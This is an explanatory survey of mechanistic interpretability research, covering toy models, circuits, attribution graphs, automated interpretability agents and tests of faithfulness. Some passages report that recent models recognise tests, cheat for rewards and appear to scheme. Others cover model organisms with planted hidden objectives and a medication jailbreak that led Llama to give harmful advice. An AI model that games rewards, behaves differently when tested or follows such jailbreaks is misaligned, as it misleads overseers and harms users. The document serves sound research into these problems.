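Induction heads are the clearest example of a finding that carried over from toy models to larger ones. In 2021, Anthropic researchers worked out how these heads operate in two-layer transformers without MLPs. In 2022, they reported heads that behave the same way in much larger language models and proposed that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Their evidence for that proposal was causal only in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

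Superposition was the main reason for building SAEs, which do find readable features in production models, but it is now contested. Cammarata's retrained image models suggest that a shortage of neurons is not what makes networks mix unrelated concepts. The toy networks show that sharing dimensions can be useful, but not how much real networks do it. They also do not imply that every neuron will respond to a mix of features with no main one. In some toy networks, a neuron had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so its strongest activations nearly always indicated the same feature. Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function is therefore compatible with some superposition, and the dispute depends largely on whether the weaker activations matter.

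The rotation algorithm is more specialised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, calls the trigonometric account elegant but specific to modular addition. Even on that task, some networks learn a less intuitive procedure called the Pizza algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. The algorithm is therefore not limited to transformers, but this model was also learning modular addition, so the result provides little evidence about models with broader abilities.

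### The case for starting small

Researchers can check a small network on every possible input. Nanda and colleagues could examine every pair of numbers, whereas nobody can run a language model on every prompt.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao hopes to work up from small models to larger ones. Researchers would develop better measures of interpretability and improve their scores until they had an interpretable GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models. Studying it would teach them how to make an interpretable GPT-2. If the same patterns kept appearing, they could also design more efficient methods that use them. Weight-sparse training could therefore be useful even if it never works on the most capable models. One commenter wanted to start even smaller, with one-layer models, and move to two and then four layers only after fully understanding the simpler ones.

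ARC also thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. Large language models can easily do these tasks, so ARC considers understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large models.

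### Sixteen neurons

ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. Its standard for an explanation is unusually strict. Researchers have to use the explanation to calculate an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, and this estimate must be at least as good as one from testing random examples with the same amount of computation.

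For a full understanding, ARC also counts the "surprise" in an explanation, measured in bits. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, and finding that two quantities agree to within one part in 2,048 adds about 11. Anything the explanation leaves surprising also adds to the total, which should be no greater than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network. Without this limit, researchers could "explain" a network by listing everything it does.

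| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Full explanation, about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Explanation probably more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, no adequate estimate |

ARC understood the smallest network well enough to write a perfect version by hand. After reading the first number, its two neurons hold max(0, *x*<sub>0</sub>) and max(0, −*x*<sub>0</sub>). After the second, they hold

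$$A = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_0), \qquad B = \max(0,\; x_0 - x_1)$$

If the numbers are 3 and 5, *A* is 2 and *B* is 0, so the network classifies the first number as the second largest. The trained network does nearly the same, but two quantities that should be equal differ slightly. ARC calculated the error rate from that difference.

ARC explained the smallest network by separately analyzing each region of inputs where its output follows one linear formula. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so this does not work for the 432-parameter network. There, the researchers looked instead for groups of neurons with few connections to the rest. They found five neurons that track the largest number so far, some of them leaving out one recent number. By extending this idea, they built a 22-neuron network that was right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one.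 But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons had dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to anything in their design. They also had no way to account for their approximation errors, which grew as they moved to more complicated neurons.

One reader of the post found a formula that explained about 99% of the variation in four neurons, using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another reader, Martin Keane, noticed that the network behaves differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. Once the inactive neurons at each step are known, the remaining calculation is linear, and Keane worked out a separate version for each pair of positions. ARC had asked for an estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights, and Keane was unsure whether this analysis qualified.

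Keane's result resembles a possibility that a mathematician raised in a comment on Gao's essay. A network might have a good explanation for each small region of its data but no single explanation for all of it. If so, researchers could know how a model handles every situation they have examined but be unable to say anything about the others.

ARC has since turned to networks with random weights. Announcing a contest later in 2026, it wrote that such estimates are hard for trained networks "even for tiny models". The contest, with planned prizes of at least $100,000, therefore uses random weights, but even then ARC's own methods break down as the networks get deeper. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure that training adds, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new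 executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

These difficulties suggest that a complete explanation of a large model will be hard to achieve, but they do not rule out Gao's plan. Gao would accept weaker tests at first and train networks to be readable, which AlgZoo's networks were not. Researchers have found many useful explanations, including the one for modular addition, without having to meet ARC's standard.

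### The case for production models

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not count toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, or constructed model organisms as robustly useful settings for exploration. DeepMind's team thinks they differ so much from the most capable models that researchers can easily spend their time on quirks that will not generalise. The team still thinks great projects on them are possible, but expects those projects to have a more convincing goal and proxy task.

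The team also wants to study behaviour that small models do not show. Recent models recognise when they are being tested, cheat to earn rewards and sometimes appear to scheme. If today's models show only a poor version of a problem, the team would usually wait for more capable models instead of building an artificial substitute.

Small networks can still show some relevant abilities. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) describes how a network plans its moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path form. DeepMind's team itself cites Othello-GPT as a successful discovery. But studying either network could not show why a language model acts differently when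 it recognises a test.

### Model organisms

A model organism, such as the one in the hidden-objective game, combines the size of a modern model with a known answer. DeepMind's team recommends tests of this kind for comparing methods but would not normally choose a model organism for open-ended exploration. This is consistent, because a test needs a known answer, while exploration is meant to reveal how models behave when nobody has planted anything.

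The evidence on how closely planted traits resemble natural ones is indirect and mixed. In the replicated hidden-objective model, training on some biases also strengthened others that the researchers had left out of training, as would be expected if the model had learned a general goal. But Smith and colleagues warn that a model trained to give one person wrong answers may have learned only a reflex. In AuditBench, the tools worked much better on some models trained on documents than on some trained on conversations. If the way researchers plant a trait matters this much, success on one model organism may not carry over to another, let alone to a natural case.

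Emergent misalignment partly avoids the problem of studying behaviour that was trained in deliberately, because researchers choose the narrow training data but don't directly train the wider misbehaviour that appears. Researchers could also study a trait that some models were deliberately trained to have and others acquired without anyone intending it. One such trait is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned unintentionally and which researchers have trained into open-weight models. They could develop a method on the deliberately trained models, where they know what caused the behaviour, and then try it on a model that acquired the trait unintentionally.

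Natural language autoencoders have helped with both a trait that was planted deliberately (the objective in Anthropic's auditing game) and one that arose by accident (an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answering in Russian). However, these problems were very different, and one method's success on both does not show how often results on model organisms carry over to production models.

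## One circuit in depth or many behaviours by automation

A language model does far more than researchers can explain in detail. They can study one behaviour until they know which parts of the network produce it, or use automated tools to cover many behaviours less thoroughly. The standard example of a deep study is the work on the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, which Gao and Casper both use for comparison. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), believed their study was the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end.

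### Twenty-six attention heads

The task is to predict the next word of a sentence about two people, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

The researchers worked backwards from the answer with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output, along one route through the network, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that route mattered. They first found the heads that directly affect the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

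| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction | Use that record to signal that "John" has occurred twice |
| Duplicate-token | Give the same signal by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
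| Negative name mover | Push against "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. When the researchers fed a name through one of these heads, the same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry two signals, the name to avoid and its position, and the position matters more. The researchers were surprised to find backup heads, which took over when all the name movers were removed, so the preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

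### Tests, gaps and later checks

Wang and colleagues measured performance by *F*, the average margin between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The whole model *M* had a margin of 3.56. The circuit *C*, with every other head replaced by its average output, came within 0.46 of that, so it was 87% faithful. To find out whether the circuit was complete, the researchers removed the same set of heads *K* from both and compared the results:

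$$\left|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\right|$$

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its circuit contains everything the model uses by removing the same heads from both and comparing their margins for the correct answer. If the circuit is complete, the two margins should stay close whichever heads are removed. They did when random heads or a whole class were removed. But a search for the worst possible set found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's normal margin, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a margin that differed from the model's by only 0.1, so it looked more faithful than the full circuit although it was less complete.

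The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, a second "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 rated the wrong name more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding a sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. But the rule "give the name that is not repeated" doesn't pick out a name when both are repeated, and GPT-2 still rated "Mary" more likely about 77% of the time, so something besides this rule must be contributing.

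The researchers could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers contribute. GPT-2 could still do the task when any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together. Although the study had five authors, they ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

Later work suggests that the single circuit is more like an average of several. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into groups according to the prompt's format. GPT-2 even works differently depending on whether "Mary" or "John" comes first. Labels for individual heads can also oversimplify. Researchers studying the same task in another model, Pythia-160M, had called one head a previous-token head. *Pitfalls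 in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked that head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### A graph for each prompt

In March 2025, Anthropic proposed a middle course of training a general tool once and then using it to explain one prompt at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a small number of features. In their version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

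When the researchers replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with transcoder features, the result chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add "error nodes" containing whatever the transcoder missed, which makes the output match exactly. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The influence of one feature *s* on another feature *t* is then a simple product:

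$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. Contributions like this form an attribution graph. The graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes about nine tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test their interpretation by changing those features in the original model.

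*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then output "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the output to "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

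Their best-known finding concerns rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude write a different line that led naturally to "habit". When the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude can choose a rhyme first and write towards it. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either Claude does not always plan or the transcoder misses some plans.

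Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, the insight covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and they called their published cases a biased sample. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs don't show why the model moved information from one place to another. They also contain error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

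Groups at several organisations have since reproduced many of the findings on open models, though usually with less striking behaviours. In their joint account, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others point out that a graph shows how a model adds 57 and 39, not how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs showed only something like a table of memorised sums, perhaps because the transcoder had broken the helix into separate features.

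### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word caused the model to write that word and also shaped the words leading up to it. In one test, the models continued "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that has planned "accountant" should write "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an". But boosting the features for the planned word also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

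The rhyming result carried over less well. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often selected a rhyme in advance, but unlike Claude, they seldom shaped the line to reach it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results, with evidence of planning in rhymes and question answering across 23 open models. The studies used different tests, and the choice of test matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping the activations changes it, and only the swapping test can show that the model uses the information.

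### Automating the search and the labels

Testing every component by intervention takes a lot of computation, so recent search methods estimate the results from gradients. For a neuron with activation *m*, the estimate is

$$\alpha = m \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{target}}{\partial m}$$

where the target is the output that researchers want to explain. If *m* is 3 and a small increase in *m* raises the target by 0.2 per unit, the neuron gets a score of 0.6. One backward pass through the network scores every neuron at once. But the choice of method can change the answer completely. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) ran two gradient-based methods on the indirect object task and measured how faithful the circuits were as they grew. One method scored 0.87 and the other −0.97.

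Researchers have also automated the labelling of neurons. They score each description by how well a language model can use it to predict the neuron's activations. In the 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt reported that open models with only 8 billion parameters could write descriptions as good as people's or slightly better. Steinhardt had co-written the indirect object study two years earlier and now works on automation at Transluce.

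Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a project by Transluce and Stanford, joined the steps together. Their system traces a circuit through a model's neurons, groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the input and affect the output in similar ways, and describes each group. On the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared its descriptions of eight groups with an expert's by how well each predicted the neurons' behaviour:

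| Describing | Expert | ADAG |
|---|---|---|
| What the group responds to | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group does to the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

These are correlations, so 1 would be perfect. The comparison favours the machine because it could submit the best of 20 attempts. For effects on the output, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions used to score them.

The researchers then studied a jailbreak in which a hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that ADAG had labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88%, though it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activity of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%. Switching off a group labelled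 "urgent medication reminders" stopped the harmful advice entirely, but the label was misleading, because those neurons seemed to handle following instructions in general.

Some researchers no longer read individual graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected attribution graphs than answers unfaithful to their sources, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart by graph structure.

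### Agents that run the experiments

Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one did. It could inspect attention patterns, use the logit lens, write new prompts and swap activations between prompts. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones but did not consistently match them, though a few seemed more accurate. It did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one attempt.

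The comparison had a flaw that the researchers found only by looking for it. When they asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit, it listed the heads by number and described their roles, without running any experiments. GPT-5, which marked the answers, remembered the circuit too. To see whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a scrambled copy:

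$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{scrambled result}$$

Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence at least partly. Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels, which could mean that Claude remembered the answer or could still detect the pattern.

They also devised a test that doesn't require a published answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On a scale where higher is better, the published grouping of heads for the indirect object task scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The agent had found some structure, but less than the human researchers had. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and a current model might well do better.

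### Training an interpreter

In December 2025, Steinhardt's *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* criticised both sides of the pragmatic–ambitious debate. It argued that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how a network builds complex computations out of simpler ones, and that ambitious research is very indirect and may be impossible. Steinhardt proposed training an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning about another model's internals, such as predicting the effects of interventions. The assistant might come to understand the model better than any person does, so its design must also force it to share what it has learned.

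In Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder reduces a model's activations to 16 active concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. Activation oracles have no such bottleneck, so a person cannot check their answers against a short list of concepts.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez objects that an assistant trained to predict behaviour may give explanations that sound right but do not help anyone catch mistakes. A flat list of 16 concepts also omits how the concepts combine, which Steinhardt accuses pragmatic researchers of neglecting. Steinhardt suggests replacing the list with logical formulas. Barez would judge an explanation by whether an expert, such as a doctor, can use it to spot an error and whether the resulting correction works. This test is more demanding, but Barez's system is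 still a proposal.

### Which behaviours to study

Two of the six circuits in Haklay's test were for the indirect object task, in different models. The others were for comparing numbers, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects and remembering which box holds what. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the usual reasons for reusing the indirect object task: the answer is a single token, researchers can vary the template in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. These reasons are sensible for any one project, but together they lead the field back to the same few tasks.

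Tractability is only one reason to choose a behaviour, and it often conflicts with the others:

| Behaviour | Tractability | Safety relevance | Novelty | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | High | Low | Low by now | Low, chosen because a simple rule solves it |
| Planning a rhyme | Fairly high, since the rhyme's position is known | Indirect, since a model might also plan misconduct silently | High in 2025 | Uncertain, since models differ |
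| Harmful medical advice | Moderate, since someone must judge each answer | High | Moderate | Low, if it rests on one jailbreak |
| Randomly chosen prompts | Low | Usually low | Varies | High |

Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Their success shows that a network can contain a circuit people can largely understand, but it is little evidence of how often networks do. Attribution graphs raise the same problem. Suppose researchers get a readable graph for 25% of prompts and see multi-step reasoning in 80% of those, or 20% of all prompts. The true figure could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other prompts involve such reasoning, to 95%, if all of them do, and analysing more prompts that yield readable graphs would not narrow that range.

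Well-studied tasks are still useful for testing a new tool because researchers know roughly what it should find, which is why ADAG's developers began with the Dallas task. But a model trained on the literature can now recall the expected answer, so researchers need to test agents on unpublished circuits.

### When research labour is cheap

Until recently, a person had to read every graph. Lindsey and colleagues needed one to two hours to understand a typical successful one, not counting later checks. ADAG groups and labels the nodes automatically, and Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on individual neurons before describing them. Automation makes deep studies easier as well as broad ones. An agent could run the checks that Wang's team had no time for, then repeat the analysis with other sentence formats.

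Researchers can therefore choose behaviours at random, or for their importance to safety, and accept that many attempts will fail. Recording the failures would also show how far the successes generalise. People would then spend most of their time checking results. If agents produced 10,000 explanations, nobody could review them all, but experts could review a random 200. If they found that 20% of those were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 14% and 26%. Researchers would then know how far to trust the collection as a whole, though not which explanations to discard.

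Automation helps less where the tools are the obstacle. The joint account of attribution graphs reports that error nodes often block researchers from tracing the important circuits, and they would also block an agent reading the same graph.

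## Rigour or speed

Anyone who checks an explanation of a network, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, has to decide how hard to try to disprove it. A strict test can take longer than the original research, but a lenient one may pass a wrong explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one of the strictest tests. Researchers write their hypothesis as a diagram of which parts of the network matter and what each one computes. They then swap in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference.

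In Redwood's example, a network reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C don't matter. A test on the input (5, 6, 7) could go as follows:

1. D should report "yes", so the test picks another input at random for which D should also report "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
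2. For (8, 0, 4), A should report "yes" and B "no". The test takes A's activation from another input whose first number is above 3, and B's from one whose second number is not.
3. It takes C's activation from any input at all. Even A and B get the numbers they supposedly ignore from unrelated inputs.
4. D combines these activations, and the network finishes its calculation.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should do about as well as before. Researchers repeat this many times and calculate how much performance survives:

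$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Each *L* is an average error. For a network that judges whether brackets balance, *L*<sub>random</sub> is the average error when the researchers shuffle the correct answers. Two partial hypotheses about this network recovered 88% and 84%, but a more specific hypothesis combining them recovered only 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

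The test also helped the team improve an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model. A simple version recovered 35% of performance. After the team let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and made a few other changes, the explanation recovered 86%.

A high score still does not prove that a hypothesis is correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one the network uses. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that normally work against the behaviour. Redwood suggested having an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether its score falls.

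### How the ablation changes the verdict

Redwood swaps in real activations because setting a component to zero, or to its average, can put the network in a state it never normally enters. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven well-known studies and found no two used the same ablation method. They also retested the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects, which originally scored 87%. Under other reasonable methods it scored above 100%, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does, or below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong one.

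Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the result. Suppose the model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margin is 2 points on both. Averaging the margins first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

Often no single method is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network, built from a known program, that reports the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same in every input. Swapping in the activation from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection look unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero destroys the position information and makes the connection look essential. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends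 on whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

Gao's team at OpenAI replaced deleted parts with averages over all the training data. The GPT-2 study had used averages over similar sentences, which preserve whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao calls the OpenAI test slightly stronger, though still weaker than causal scrubbing.

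Published circuits may also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference to how well those two matched the model.

### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for chance, so some seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

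The paper proposes running the same method on random copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, none of which matches the real network, *p* is 1/21, or just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this on probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Their accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT had computed anything, but the result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, since even a random network passes on telling words like "awful". In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

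The paper goes further and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network an explanation *e* should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure a wrong answer. Its error is then

$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q\big)$$

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers would report this error, how much the result varies with the data and random seed, and which other explanations do equally well. More data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty but cannot decide between explanations that give the same answers to every question asked.

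### Several circuits for one behaviour

The paper illustrates this with a network in which units A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The network still works when one unit is removed, so three circuits pass an ablation test: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the choice, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out B alone, and the matching test on B rules out A alone.

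*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When the researchers tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the neurons, they still found 159 perfect matches. In further experiments, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one circuit explanation.

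Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, which is mildly encouraging because language models learn many tasks. Any of a network's explanations may be good enough to predict its ordinary behaviour, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour has to find every mechanism that can produce it.

### The patching illusion

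Interventions can mislead too. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input while copying in some activations from a run on another, and check whether the answer changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, so the third does all the work. Now suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units:

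$$(1, 0, 1) \;\to\; (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The patch uses differences in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second one, so the output changes exactly as if the researcher had found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 on the indirect object task. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, so patching single directions is not always misleading.

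Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the method that found these directions, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the check to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides consider genuine. The unit kept only 20% of its effect, so the check can reject a correct explanation. They also pointed out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find anything. Their toy calculation shows that the check is not conclusive by itself, but a direction that has a large effect is still suspicious when the layer containing it has almost none.

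### The case for speed

Most early ideas in research are wrong, and a quick test can rule out many of them before anyone spends weeks on a thorough one. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas are right and that a thorough test takes 20 days. Testing them all thoroughly would take 2,000 days. If a one-day test passes every right idea and 20% of the wrong ones, running it first leaves 28 ideas and reduces the total to 660 days. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration is based on similar reasoning. But 18 of the 28 remaining ideas are wrong, so most of the results would be wrong if a team published after only the quick test.

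The strictest tests can also fail to guide researchers, because every method scores zero on them. Gao responds that the field should reward rigour more, because otherwise stricter papers look no more impressive than earlier ones.

The history of causal scrubbing supports Gao's diagnosis. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it "makes your explanations look bad". Shlegeris thinks they look bad because they are unimpressive, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Redwood gave up interpretability research within months. Shlegeris now recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. Gao and Shlegeris agree about the incentives but disagree about whether faithful explanations of large models are achievable.

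A low score is also hard to interpret. A few months after publishing the method, one member of the team said in a discussion that they no longer knew whether an explanation that recovers half the performance is mostly right or basically wrong. The test is more informative on small networks. Another participant reported that the explanation of modular addition by rotation had held up quite well.

### Web articles, forum posts and peer review

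*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the field's habits to its origins. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying neurons, probes and attention in language models, and had a workshop from 2018 and a track at a main conference from 2020. Mechanistic interpretability started separately, with image models, in a series of web articles by OpenAI researchers. Some of those researchers moved to Anthropic, which began a similar series on language models in 2021. Popular guides for newcomers often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022 and so leave out most of the older work.

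Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the mechanistic interpretability community often reinvents methods and repeats debates from older NLP research. By 2019, for example, NLP researchers knew that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Interpretability researchers were still finding similar problems in 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older NLP tradition, but they acknowledge that researchers in the newer community more often test their claims about attention by intervention.

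Informal publishing is faster. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a mathematical theory of what makes an explanation faithful, and it took 28 months from submission to publication in a journal. The reply to Makelov's paper appeared about two months after it. Causal scrubbing was published in a forum post, and its developers' later doubts appear directly below it, which is rare for a journal article.

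Peer review has not produced common standards either. At least four of the seven studies Miller compared appeared at major peer-reviewed conferences. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), an academic survey, found that most studies in the field devise their own evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure.

### Replication

Outsiders can repeat some company research on open models, though rarely at the same scale. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) used public SAEs for a Llama model to repeat Anthropic's main results on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found similar features and could steer with them, but lacked the resources to be exhaustive. Their examples show that such features exist in another model, but not how common they are.

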